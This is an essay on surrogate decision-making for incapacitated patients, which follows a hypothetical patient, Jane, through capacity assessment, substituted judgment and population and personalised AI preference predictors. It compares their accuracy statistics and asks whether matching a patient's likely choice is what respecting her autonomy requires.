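# What respecting autonomy requires of systems that stand in for a person's decisions

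## Who decides when a person cannot?

Adults ordinarily make their own decisions about medical treatment, money and daily life. When illness or injury leaves a person unable to decide, a spouse, a child or a doctor has to decide instead, and perhaps in future a computer program that predicts what the person would have wanted. Healthy people also hand over decisions to assistants, brokers and, increasingly, software. A *stand-in* is any person or system that makes a decision on another person's behalf. Ethicists mostly agree that a stand-in must respect the person's autonomy, which is roughly her standing to run her own life. They disagree about what that respect involves when she is no longer the one deciding.

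Jane, a hypothetical patient, is 84 and has been an observant Catholic all her life. She is unconscious in hospital with pneumonia. Her doctors can put her on a ventilator, or they can keep her comfortable and let the illness run its course. With the ventilator she may recover, or she may survive but depend on others for everything. She left no written instructions. Her son wants the ventilator, and her daughter is sure their mother would not want it.

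### Capacity and how often patients lack it

Jane lacks *capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision when it needs to be made. Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* lists the four abilities clinicians usually look for: the patient can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to her, reason about her options and communicate a choice. Schwan imagines two cancer patients, Jill and Jack, who can each choose chemotherapy, which could give them up to two years, or palliative care, which would give them about six months. Both choose chemotherapy. Jill has weighed the options, but Jack is confused by complications from a broken crown and understands neither the difference in time nor the suffering the treatment would cause. Only Jill's choice settles which treatment the patient will receive.

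A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. In *Admission to intensive care*, a review about patients aged 80 and over, Joynt and Schwarz (2026) point out that the same patient can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another, and that capacity fluctuates enough in critical illness that doctors need to test it repeatedly. People with mild or moderate cognitive impairment may still be able to help set the goals of their treatment. Patients can lack capacity even when they are conscious, and can have it even when they make choices their doctors think unreasonable. Schwan adds that, on the usual view, the standard for capacity is also higher when the stakes are higher.

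Estimates of how many hospital patients lack decision-making capacity vary by study and setting. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) pooled 58 studies and estimated that about a third of patients in medical settings lacked capacity, with a confidence interval of 25% to 44%. *Mental Capacity for Medical Treatment Decisions in Medical and Surgical Hospital Inpatients* (Murphy, 2019) found a somewhat lower share among 300 patients in Ireland. Schwan reports a 2011 review that also covered people outside hospital, which gives a useful baseline.

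| Group | Share lacking capacity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy elderly adults | 2.8% | Schwan |
| People with mild cognitive impairment | 20% | Schwan |
| Medical inpatients | 26% | Schwan |
| Medical and surgical inpatients, Ireland | 27.7% | Murphy |
| Patients in medical settings, pooled | 34% | Lepping and colleagues |
| Patients in psychiatric settings, pooled | 45% | Lepping and colleagues |

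Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, still use the estimate that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults cannot decide for themselves, based on studies from 2004 and 2018.

Hospital staff recognise much less incapacity than this. Cartwright, Indranoi and colleagues (2026), in *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, repeat the 26% figure for medical inpatients and add that clinicians recognise only 42% of the cases. On a ward of 100 patients, staff would recognise about 11 of the 26 who lacked capacity. The other 15 would go on making their own decisions, and nobody would look for a stand-in. Lack of training may be part of the reason. Of the 71 trainee doctors whom Cartwright and colleagues surveyed, 58% assessed capacity at least weekly, but 44% had never been taught how. A British audit is consistent with staff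 missing cases, though it doesn't prove that they do. Gan, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making capacity in older medical in-patients*, followed 892 consecutive patients with an average age of 83, and staff saw a need to assess only 16% of them. When staff did assess patients, they found capacity lacking 61% of the time, and 82% of the time where the patient had delirium.

The situation in intensive care is the reverse of that on the wards. Joynt and Schwarz write that only a small proportion of critically ill older patients keep the capacity to make decisions.

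### Surrogates and the standards they follow

A *surrogate* is a person, usually a relative, who decides for a patient without capacity. *A Scenario-Based Investigation of Surrogate Decision Making for Older Adults* (Zhao, Katz and Teaster, 2020) gives background figures suggesting that surrogates make treatment decisions for about 40% of hospitalised adults, 70% of older adults and up to 95% of the critically ill. The first figure is higher than most estimates of incapacity, so all three are best treated as rough. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* covers 748 surrogates of intensive-care patients in the United States. Their average age was 56, 72% were the patient's spouse or child, and half had been surrogates before. A third of the patients died in intensive care, and in 92% of those deaths doctors had limited life support beforehand, so these families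 commonly face decisions about when to limit treatment.

Either the patient names a surrogate in advance or the law supplies one by default. *Health Care System Distrust, Race, and Surrogate Decision-Making Regarding Code Status*, a study at three hospitals in the American Midwest, enrolled surrogates of both kinds who had faced at least one decision about resuscitation or ventilation, surgery, or where to place the patient. When more than one relative could hold authority under state law, the study enrolled the one the doctor had talked to most. That rule is sensible for a study, but it would be a poor way to settle a disagreement between relatives. Jane named nobody. Suppose her son and daughter have equal standing.

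The son and daughter's choice has limits that have nothing to do with Jane's wishes. Joynt and Schwarz note that in most Western jurisdictions, a patient may refuse even life-saving treatment but cannot demand treatment that doctors consider ineffective. When intensive-care beds run short, doctors allocate them by fairness rather than autonomy. The son and daughter can argue over Jane's ventilator only because the doctors think it might work and one is available.

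Within those limits, Funer and Hempeler describe an order of standards that they call widely accepted. A patient with capacity decides for herself. Failing that:

1. The surrogate follows instructions that the patient gave while she had capacity, ideally in writing.
2. Where she left none that fit, the surrogate uses *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided with capacity. Her values, her past choices and her remarks on related subjects are the evidence.
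3. Where nobody knows anything of her preferences or values, or where she never had capacity, the surrogate goes by her *best interests*: whatever would benefit her most, judged by what a reasonable person in her situation would prefer.

The first step relies on the *advance directive*, in which a person states, while she still can, who should decide for her later and how. Doctors encourage patients to prepare one through *advance care planning*, conversations in which patient and staff work out what she wants from future treatment. Funer and Hempeler rank such instructions above any reconstruction of her wishes because the instructions are better evidence of what she wants and because giving them was itself an act of self-determination.

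In practice the first step fails most of the time. In the American intensive-care study just mentioned, 40% of patients had completed a directive before they were admitted. Directives are often vague, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) adds that they often fail to address the circumstances that arise. Some countries treat them as binding and others as advice. Even a clearly stated wish may not be reflected in a patient's care orders. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports a study in which the care orders in the medical record agreed with the patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time.

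Scholars disagree somewhat about how settled the rest of the order is. Joynt and Schwarz see no clear ethical consensus on how to respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost capacity and may die. They treat the patient's presumed will and her best interests as two legitimate approaches, whereas Funer and Hempeler rank one above the other. The difference is probably smaller in practice. As Refolo and colleagues observe, a person's preferences are strong evidence of what is good for her, so a surrogate who starts from best interests still has to ask what she would have wanted.

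So Jane's children have to ask that question, and general knowledge of old people won't answer it. Joynt and Schwarz cite several studies in which older patients put a high value on staying alive, and a large body of mostly Western research in which older people rated permanent dependency as worse than death. The son could cite the first group of studies in favor of intensive care, and the daughter could cite the second against it. The doctors might propose a *time-limited trial*, which means starting the ventilator for an agreed number of days and stopping if Jane gets no better. The trial would show more about her lungs and give the family time to think, but it could not show which risks she would have accepted for the sake of recovering.

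### What autonomy consists in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulation and distorting outside forces. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, describes an autonomous life as one shaped to a considerable extent by the values and choices of the person who lives it. Because people's choices don't always reflect their values, Enoch distinguishes two concerns within autonomy in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over what is one's own to decide. *Non-alienation*, which other philosophers, including Schwan, call authenticity, is having a life that fits one's own deep commitments.

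Schwan illustrates each with a pair of cases. Pat and Chris both arrive unconscious at an emergency room, and each will die without a blood transfusion. Pat would consent if she were awake. Chris is a Christian Scientist whose convictions forbid it. Neither is making a decision, so the cases differ only in non-alienation, which gives doctors a reason to transfuse Pat that they don't have with Chris. Sally and Hugo are awake but late for a lunchtime talk. Both recently started a low-carb diet, and a colleague who is picking up lunch texts to ask what they want. Sally asks for the salad and Hugo for the hoagie. Their commitments are the same, so if Hugo should get his sandwich, as it seems he should, the reason is that his lunch is his to decide.

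Either concern can apply to someone who lacks capacity. Chris still has his faith when he is unconscious. Schwan also imagines Dilara, who has moderate dementia, cannot follow the basic facts about dialysis, and refuses it: "I'd like my blood to stay in my body." Her refusal surely counts for something, even if the doctors should perhaps treat her anyway, and it engages her sovereignty. In Schwan's view, capacity matters because it is a sign that the two concerns will favor the same choice. Someone who understands her situation and reasons well about it will probably choose what fits her deepest commitments, so deferring to her serves both.

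Jane is making no decision for anyone to defer to, and she neither left instructions nor picked a surrogate. Unless she had wishes about who should decide for her and how, only non-alienation remains of the two. Schwan defines it as the fit between a person's deep commitments and "a choice or outcome". The difference between a choice and an outcome matters more for a stand-in than for most purposes, because the outcome could suit Jane perfectly even if the reasoning behind it had nothing to do with her.

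### Two stand-ins for Jane

Suppose the daughter is right, and Jane, able to think it over, would have refused the ventilator. One stand-in looks up Jane's age and district, finds that most women of 84 from that district refuse ventilators, and refuses on her behalf. Jane would have made the same choice, but she never thought of herself in terms of her age or district, and she would never have let either settle a question of life and death. Another stand-in, her son, thinks hard about her faith, what she said when his father was dying and what she prayed for, and concludes that she would have felt bound to accept the ventilator. He has reasoned entirely from her own values but reached the wrong answer.

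Three terms need defining before anyone can say which of them respected Jane more. A person has a *preference* when she favours one option over another; in this version, Jane prefers not to be put on a ventilator. A *reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an option, as Jane's beliefs about a good death do for her. A person *endorses* a desire, value or reason when she accepts it, on reflection, as her own. Jane endorses her faith as a guide to how she should die. Her age may be excellent evidence of what she would choose, but it is not one of her reasons for choosing it.

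On the *preference-satisfaction view*, a stand-in respects a person's autonomy by delivering the option she prefers or would prefer. The lookup by age therefore succeeded and the son, despite his care, failed. The view's obvious strength is that Jane has to live or die with the treatment, not with anyone's reasoning about it. The rival view imposes an *endorsement test*, which requires the decision to rest on considerations she would accept as reasons, or at least would not reject. By that test the lookup failed even though its answer was right, and the son respected his mother's autonomy in a way the lookup did not. Each stand-in may have respected a different part of her autonomy, but someone still has to decide which part should take priority when a hospital can respect only one.

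When all surrogates were human, a stand-in that decided for a patient from facts such as age and place of residence was largely a philosopher's thought experiment. Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want, but they rarely base their guess on where the patient lives. Researchers have now proposed *preference predictors*, systems that output which treatment a patient would probably choose, and some of these would use such facts.

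The same problem arises with software agents that answer mail, book travel and buy things for healthy people who can still decide for themselves. Suppose such an agent declines a wedding invitation because users with similar calendars usually decline. Its user would also have declined, but because she and the bride have not spoken for ten years. She might still object when she finds out how the agent reached the decision, even though she wanted the same result. Unlike Jane, she can say so and reverse the decision, so the case involves her sovereignty as well as her non-alienation.

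AI systems trained on human preferences raise the problem at a larger scale. Developers commonly show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train the model towards the answers that people pick. This is one form of *value learning*, in which a system infers what people want or value from their choices, ratings or statements. The comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not why, unless the developers also ask.

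## How do systems predict what a person would choose?

The lookup that refused a ventilator for Jane used two facts about her, her age and her district. Researchers have proposed systems that would use many more facts and that differ mainly in where those facts come from. A *population-based predictor* (PPP) infers a person's choice from survey data on people with similar characteristics. A *personalised predictor* (P4, for "personalised patient preference predictor") uses data from or about the person herself, typically by adapting a language model to her.

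### From a survey to a probability

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a hypothetical 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. His doctor enters his illness and characteristics into a computer, which searches a database for the wishes of similar people. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in his condition, the doctor has strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

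Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, turned this idea into a detailed plan. Their PPP starts with a survey of 110 to 130 questions, which researchers would put to a representative sample of adults in a region such as the United States. Up to 83 of the questions are about the respondent's demographics, health, mood, religion, politics, attitudes to death, favourite activities and experience of hospitals. Six more are about general goals, such as whether to prolong life even if that lowers its quality. The rest are about what the respondent would want in 10 to 20 imagined situations in which she could not decide for herself.

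Earlier questionnaires tended to name a disease and a treatment, asking, for example, whether someone with Alzheimer's would want gallbladder surgery. They often left out what would happen to the patient afterwards, which is much of what people care about. Rid and Wendler would instead describe how impaired the patient already is, how burdensome and risky the treatment is, the possible outcomes, how likely each is and how long it would last. In one of their examples, an unconscious patient can have high-burden treatment with a good chance of returning to good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition and a slight chance of death. The alternative is palliative care and death. Respondents would say whether they wanted the treatment and how strongly. They could also record refusals of particular treatments, such as blood products.

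Recruiting the sample may be harder than writing the questions. People who don't like to think about incapacity and death are likely to refuse the survey. They are also the least likely to have left an advance directive, so the predictor could be least accurate for the patients who most need it.

Statisticians would next look for correlations between respondents' characteristics and their choices. A *predictive input* is a fact that a system uses as evidence of what a person would choose. Rid and Wendler cite research linking treatment preferences to characteristics including age, gender, race, marital status, education, income, religiousness and fear of suffering. The method doesn't require anyone to understand why a link exists. Rid and Wendler note that owning a pet or liking the color yellow might turn out to correlate with wanting maximal treatment. They add in a footnote that asking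 respondents *why* they hold their preferences might be useful, but they don't pursue the idea. So the researchers would learn from the survey that a respondent was religious and wanted treatment, but not whether she wanted it because of her religion.

When a patient like Jane arrives, her doctors match her situation to the survey's categories and enter her characteristics. Both steps can go wrong. Doctors may disagree about whether weeks on a ventilator count as an intermediate or a high burden. They can look up facts such as Jane's age and sex, but she would not count most of these as reasons for her choice. To learn facts closer to her reasons, such as how religious she was and how much she feared suffering, they would have to ask her children, and relatives tend to project their own attitudes onto the patient. For these facts, the predictor has to rely on the same relatives whose guesses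 it is supposed to improve on.

A patient preference predictor (PPP) outputs the probability that a patient prefers a given option. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) gives a toy case in which doctors must choose between two options for an incapacitated man. If they know nothing about him, they should treat it as equally likely that he prefers option 1, prefers option 2 or is indifferent. Then they learn that he is 34, unmarried and a college graduate, and that among such men 90% prefer option 1, 8% prefer option 2 and 2% are indifferent. From these facts and statistics, the simplest PPP predicts with 90% confidence that he prefers option 1.

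Someone must still decide how much confidence in a prediction is enough to act on it. Requiring certainty would rule out every statistical predictor. Sharadin describes a very low bar, under which any prediction better than chance is enough if the options are medically equal and there is no other evidence of the patient's wishes. He finds it plausible that the right threshold varies with the severity of the illness, the possible outcomes and whether a directive or surrogate is available instead.

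The designers also have to decide which facts the model may use and how much weight each gets. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that these choices can lead to several reasonable models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of 84-year-old women in Jane's region would refuse the ventilator, but only 40% of those who go to Mass every week. Both percentages could be correct, yet a model that leaves out church attendance predicts that Jane would refuse, and a model that includes it predicts that she would accept.

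### What a hospital would do with the prediction

Rid and Wendler want doctors and surrogates to consult the PPP only when both the patient's wishes and her best clinical interests are unclear. If one treatment is clearly better for her, they would let a prediction outweigh her clinical interests only on compelling evidence that she strongly rejected that treatment. They mention that the prediction could serve as one more piece of information for the surrogate, as a weak default, or as a strong default. With a weak default, doctors would presumably propose the predicted treatment and drop it if the surrogate objects. A strong default would presumably take a good reason to set aside. In all three roles, the surrogate keeps the legal right to decide.

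Shalowitz and colleagues had considered going further, by letting hospitals use the predictor in place of surrogates or letting people state in their directives whether they wanted a relative or the predictor to decide for them.

Part of the appeal of these predictions is that they could relieve families' stress. Rid and Wendler report that at least a third of surrogates suffer stress from making these decisions, and that surrogates who feel sure of the patient's wishes often cope better. One of them said, "I was carrying out her wishes." But a daughter who receives a prediction with 70% confidence also learns that there is a 30% chance it is wrong, which could make a surrogate who had been sure begin to doubt. Rid and Wendler propose a controlled trial of the different roles to find out which effect is larger.

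They also worry that a hospital might adjust the model to free a bed and present the result as the patient's own wish. They therefore propose that an independent nonprofit run the PPP and put it online, where anyone could enter their own details and see its prediction. They guess that developing it would cost no more than a national medical research project, which can cost several tens of millions of dollars.

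### A predictor for one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier idea by Lamanna and Byrne, the "autonomy algorithm". It would apply machine learning to data on whole populations, including electronic health records and social media profiles, to predict a patient's preference and estimate how much confidence the prediction deserves. Health records have an advantage over surveys because they contain decisions people made while they were ill, rather than answers about imagined illness. But those decisions also reflect what the doctor recommended and what the hospital could offer, which are hard to separate from what the patient wanted.

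Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose the P4 partly in answer to critics who think that deciding for a patient from other people's data fails to respect her. They list five kinds of data that it could use:

1. Text the person has produced, such as emails, blog posts and social media posts, perhaps with transcripts of conversations with her doctor and records of her past treatment decisions.
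2. Her answers, given while she had capacity, to questions about hypothetical treatments.
3. Her choices in experiments or games that make her trade one valued thing against another, which might show values she could not easily put into words.
4. Answers about her from relatives and others close to her, probably collected after she loses capacity.
5. Population data of the kind a PPP or the autonomy algorithm would use, as a base on which to add any of the other four.

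These kinds of information differ a good deal in quality. Jane's answers to a questionnaire about ventilators bear directly on her case, but her emails may never mention illness. The fourth kind has the PPP's difficulty with relatives, since a son who misjudges his mother will also describe her wrongly to the system.

The method is *fine-tuning*. A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large general collection of writing. Developers then train it further on a much smaller collection, usually changing only the last few layers of the network, so that its output shifts towards the new material but it keeps its general command of language. For a P4, the smaller collection would be text by or about one person. Developers could give some of this text more influence by training on it more often, for instance with ten passes over Jane's medical questionnaire and one over her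 shopping history. Ideally Jane would have given permission in advance, or her surrogate would if she had not. She could also exclude material that no longer reflected her, such as old social media posts.

Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict the patient's *process preferences* as well as her choice of treatment. Process preferences are about how, by whom or from what evidence a decision is made, such as how much she would want her family involved. They also want the P4 to estimate how certain she is of each preference and how strong it is. These estimates differ from the 90% in Sharadin's example, which measures how confident the *predictor* is. A P4 might predict with 95% confidence that Jane would mildly prefer to refuse the ventilator, and also predict that she would care far more about her children not falling out over the decision. A doctor who saw only the 95% might treat a mild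 preference as a firm refusal.

A P4 should improve most on a PPP for people whose preferences are unusual. Earp and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. A PPP might predict that she would want to stop because most young women like her would, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that she would want to continue.

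When the P4 was proposed, nobody had built one for medical choices. The closest evidence came from language models fine-tuned on the work of particular philosophers. One produced answers convincingly similar to Daniel Dennett's on questions its training material did not cover. But Dennett had published a great deal of carefully argued prose, which most patients have not. Language models are also sensitive to wording. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept Sharadin's point that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness, regularly change a model's output. They reply that developers can test many prompts and combine the results, and that human judgment also varies with how people frame a question. Still, if a change in phrasing moved Jane's prediction from refusal to acceptance, her doctors would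 need to know that before relying on either prediction.

### How accurate are surrogates and predictors?

The figure usually cited is that surrogates correctly predict what a patient would choose 68% of the time. It comes from a 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, which Shalowitz and colleagues summarise in their 2007 paper. Researchers asked patients what they would want in hypothetical situations and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The studies compared 19,526 pairs of answers across 151 situations, more than 90% of which involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those the law would assign, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

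Comparing the 68% with the 50% that a coin toss would give, as people often do, is usually a mistake because patients' answers are rarely split evenly. In *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, a 2016 study of people with early dementia and their family carers, 33% of patients would want resuscitation if they fell into a coma after a severe stroke, so predicting "no" for every patient would be right 67% of the time. Only 17% of carers predicted that their relative would want it. On tube feeding in the patient's current state of health, which 65% of patients wanted, carers' agreement with the patients was no better than chance.

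Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule almost as simple as this. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gave at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used only the patient's prognosis. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above 68% probably because the comparison left out many of the harder situations. So surrogates' knowledge of the patient, which is the main argument for asking them to predict, gave them no advantage over the rule.

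This doesn't show that a PPP with more facts would do even better. Rid and Wendler expect it to, because a prediction fitted to the individual should be more accurate than one fitted to the average person. But the one direct test they discuss, a study of 401 patients and their surrogates, found no improvement from adding age, education and other characteristics. They attribute this to the sample, which was entirely over 65, about 90% white and mostly married, Protestant and in good health. That's a reasonable explanation, but it leaves their expectation untested. More recent evidence on demographics is also mixed. *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex* (2026), epocrates' summary of a large survey, describes patterns consistent enough to suggest where a doctor should start the conversation, but too varied to replace it.

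Starke and colleagues built the first working PPP to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They trained several kinds of model on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict preferences about resuscitation. Accuracy reached 70.6%, which they judged on a par with or better than typical estimates for surrogates. Earp and colleagues (2026) call the system "P4-like", but it learned from a population survey rather than one person's letters or past choices, so it is better evidence for the PPP than for the P4. The 68% figure for surrogates also comes from different patients and questions, so a fairer test is how far 70.6% exceeds the share of those Swiss participants who gave the most common answer. If that share were 65%, for example, using information about each person would have improved accuracy by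 about 6 points.

Evidence for using personal data comes from related prediction tasks. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own health after an event, most often surgery. Results were poor to moderate. The usual score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients, and the median of the best results was 0.77. Where researchers checked which inputs mattered most, the patient's own earlier ratings always came first or second, while ethnicity and socioeconomic status almost never made the top five. Rating one's knee after an operation is very different from choosing whether to live on a ventilator, but the pattern favors asking the person over relying on her demographic group.

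Accuracy also depends on how a system uses the personal data. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn an individual's moral views about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Including 20 of the person's earlier decisions in the prompt produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted the person's further choices with 82% accuracy when they had to pick a patient, and 76% in the version that allowed indecision. The 20 decisions therefore contained useful information that the language models failed to extract from the prompt. This gives some support to Earp and colleagues' plan to train on the person's data, although the successful model was far simpler than a fine-tuned language model.

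Cheng got better results from prompting in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the 70% level describes *average* patient choices, learned from data in which people's preferences were much alike. It was still unclear whether models can do as well with the people a P4 is meant for, those who differ from the average.

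The highest figure in the debate is about 85%, from a study that used interviews to adapt a language model to each participant and then had it predict her answers to survey questions. Earp and colleagues cited it in 2026 as a sign of what a P4 could reach. The 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that scores 85% correctly predicts about 68% of them, the same as the figure for surrogates, though on different questions. The ratio is still informative, since no predictor can be expected to match people more reliably than they match themselves.

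Simulated people may also be too average. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared simulated and real people's answers to a questionnaire about trust in health care. The simulated answers bunched around the middle of the scale, while the real ones were spread much more widely. A predictor with this fault could be fairly accurate overall but still wrong about people with strong and unusual convictions, like Chris the Christian Scientist.

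*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports higher agreement, 86.7%, in a small study where 15 people each trained an agent to represent them in future care decisions. This isn't comparable with a surrogate guessing without knowing the person's choice, because people who have just trained an agent and can see its answer may find it easy to agree.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that better accuracy would not make the P4 worthwhile. If there is good evidence of what a patient wanted, her family and doctors can use it without a P4, and if there isn't, a P4 has nothing useful to learn from. The second claim seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone whose digital traces are mostly shopping. The first assumes that people use the evidence well, but surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes with her were no more accurate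 than those who hadn't, and in the kidney study a small network learned a lot from 20 answers. A P4 could therefore be useful when evidence exists but is scattered or hard to weigh, though how many patients are in that situation is an open question.

### Why nobody can check the prediction that matters

All of these accuracy figures come from people who could say what they wanted. An unconscious patient can't, and Earp and colleagues give four reasons in their 2026 paper why nobody can check a prediction about her. There may be no record of what she thought about the question before she lost capacity. Nobody can ask her now, and nobody can ask her later if doctors withhold treatment and she dies. If they treat her and she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because the illness may have changed her. Balch and colleagues add that survivors judge with hindsight.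 Someone who would have refused the ventilator may well be glad of it once she is home.

The son and daughter's prediction is as hard to check as a machine's. A hospital could therefore use a predictor for years without finding out how often it was wrong. Each day's weather shows whether a forecast was right, but the doctors would see whether Jane lived, not whether she would have agreed to the treatment.

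Researchers therefore describe hypothetical situations to people with capacity, record what they say they would want, and compare their answers with the predictions of surrogates and predictive systems. Earp and colleagues suggest also testing with people who are close to losing capacity. A P4 would use only earlier data, and researchers would compare its prediction with what the person says shortly before losing capacity and, if she recovers, afterwards.

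Both tests treat a stated preference as the truth, but what people say about an imagined coma may not be what they would choose in the real situation. The tests probably also overstate how accurate surrogates are. Shalowitz and colleagues note that a real surrogate has to take in medical facts under stress and grief, while a volunteer filling in a questionnaire does not. Grief doesn't affect a predictor, but someone has to fit the real case into its categories, which the volunteers never had to do. So a lead of two or three points in hypothetical cases could grow, shrink or disappear at the bedside.

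### Combining a surrogate's guess with a prediction

Suppose, even so, that the test figures hold in real cases. A surrogate is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70% of the time. There are two options, equally likely in advance, and the two make their errors independently. Out of 1,000 patients:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor right** | 476 | 224 |
| **Predictor wrong** | 204 | 96 |

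With only two options, the surrogate and the predictor agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. This happens for 476 + 96 = 572 of the 1,000 patients, and their shared choice is right for 476 of them, or 83%. They disagree about the other 428 patients, and the predictor is right about 224 of those, or 52%.

Agreement between the predictor and the surrogate should reassure a family, while disagreement should leave them nearly as unsure as if they had tossed a coin. Overall, the hospital gains little accuracy, since it would get 700 patients right by always following the predictor and 680 by always following the surrogate. The second opinion mostly helps separate the patients whose wishes are fairly clear from those whose wishes are not.

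This calculation relies heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably false. When a patient has unusual wishes, her daughter and a statistical model are both likely to be wrong about them. If both are wrong about 200 patients instead of 96, with each one's overall accuracy unchanged, they agree about 780 patients and are right about 580 of them. They are then right 74% of the time when they agree, rather than 83%. When they disagree, the model is right 55% of the time.

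A predictor is more useful if it reports a probability for each patient, not just an option. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that the patient would refuse, while the surrogate, who is right 68% of the time, believes she would accept. The chance that the predictor is right and the surrogate wrong is 0.90 × 0.32 = 0.288, and the chance of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.68 = 0.068. Refusal is therefore about 81% likely, only modestly lower than before accounting for the surrogate's disagreement. If the predictor had given 55%, the same calculation would put refusal at about 37%, and the family should go with the surrogate. Refusal and acceptance are equally likely when the predictor's probability equals the surrogate's accuracy of 68%.

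For this to work, the probabilities have to be *calibrated*, meaning that of the patients for whom the system reports a 90% chance of choosing an option, about 90% would choose it. Only 24 of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed checked calibration, though those that did mostly found it was good. A language model's fluency is not evidence that the probabilities it gives are calibrated.

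Jane's two surrogates, her son and daughter, disagree. If they are equally reliable and err independently, their opinions cancel out, and the probability stays at the predictor's estimate. With the invented figure of 60% for women her age, her doctors would have a modest reason to withhold the ventilator, but there would be a 40% chance that she would have wanted it. With the figure for women who go to Mass every week, the same reasoning would favor starting it.

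## Is the choice the person would have made the right target?

The accuracy figures for surrogates and predictors measure how often their guesses match the option a person picks for herself. A hospital can use these figures to decide which method to use only if a stand-in should aim for that option.

### The case for matching her choice

It was in cases about money that English judges first asked what an incapacitated person would have decided. In the early nineteenth century, a court managing the property of a man who had lost his reason could spend it only for his benefit. Phillips and Wendler, in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, give the example of *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815), where this rule kept the court from helping close relatives in need, even if he would clearly have wanted to help them. Judges avoided the rule by considering what he would have wanted. American courts later applied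 the idea to medical treatment, as in Karen Quinlan's case in 1976.

On the preference-satisfaction view, if a judge deciding for an incapacitated man gives his niece the money he would have given her, it hardly matters whether the judge learned his wishes from a brother or from a diary. Medical decisions work the same way. Doctors respect a patient with capacity by following the choice she makes, so they respect a patient without it by following the choice she would have made. This honors her *former autonomy*, the standing she had when she could still decide.

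Phillips and Wendler imagine a patient who gradually loses her capacity to make decisions to Alzheimer's disease. Just before she loses it, doctors follow her decisions even when her family strongly objects. It would be odd if her values stopped counting a day later because she could no longer judge probabilities. They use the case to argue against letting a family's preferences decide, but it supports the preference-satisfaction view equally well.

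The view is also hard to resist when a mistake would be serious. Suppose the sister of Chris, the unconscious Christian Scientist, thinks carefully about his faith, wrongly concludes that he had privately given it up, and consents to the transfusion. Chris wakes up having received other people's blood. His sister failed to protect what he cared about, though a clerk could have done so by looking up his religion.

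Defenders of the preference-satisfaction view also need not commit to one method. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, points out that a standard can be a *measure* of whether a decision was right or a *tool* for reaching it, and that writers on surrogates often confuse the two. If the right decision is the one that matches the choice the patient would have made, telling a surrogate to imagine that choice may not be the best way to get a match, and a survey might do better. Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether it matters more which treatment decisions get made or who makes them, and left the question open. A defender of the preference-satisfaction view would say that the decisions matter more, and would use whichever method finds the right one most often.

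If there were two options, tossing a coin would match what the patient would have chosen about half the time. Someone who defends that choice as the right target can say that a patient whose coin toss matched it has no complaint, although the hospital was reckless. Anyone who thinks the hospital still wronged her must care about something besides the outcome.

### Which Jane is choosing?

Taken literally, the question of what Jane would choose if she had capacity has a silly answer, because with capacity she would probably not be unconscious with pneumonia or need a ventilator. Nagasawa (2008) objects that the question ignores the most important fact about the patient, that she cannot decide. Broström thinks a few clarifications answer this objection. The surrogate can imagine that Jane is just as ill but understands her illness for long enough to answer.

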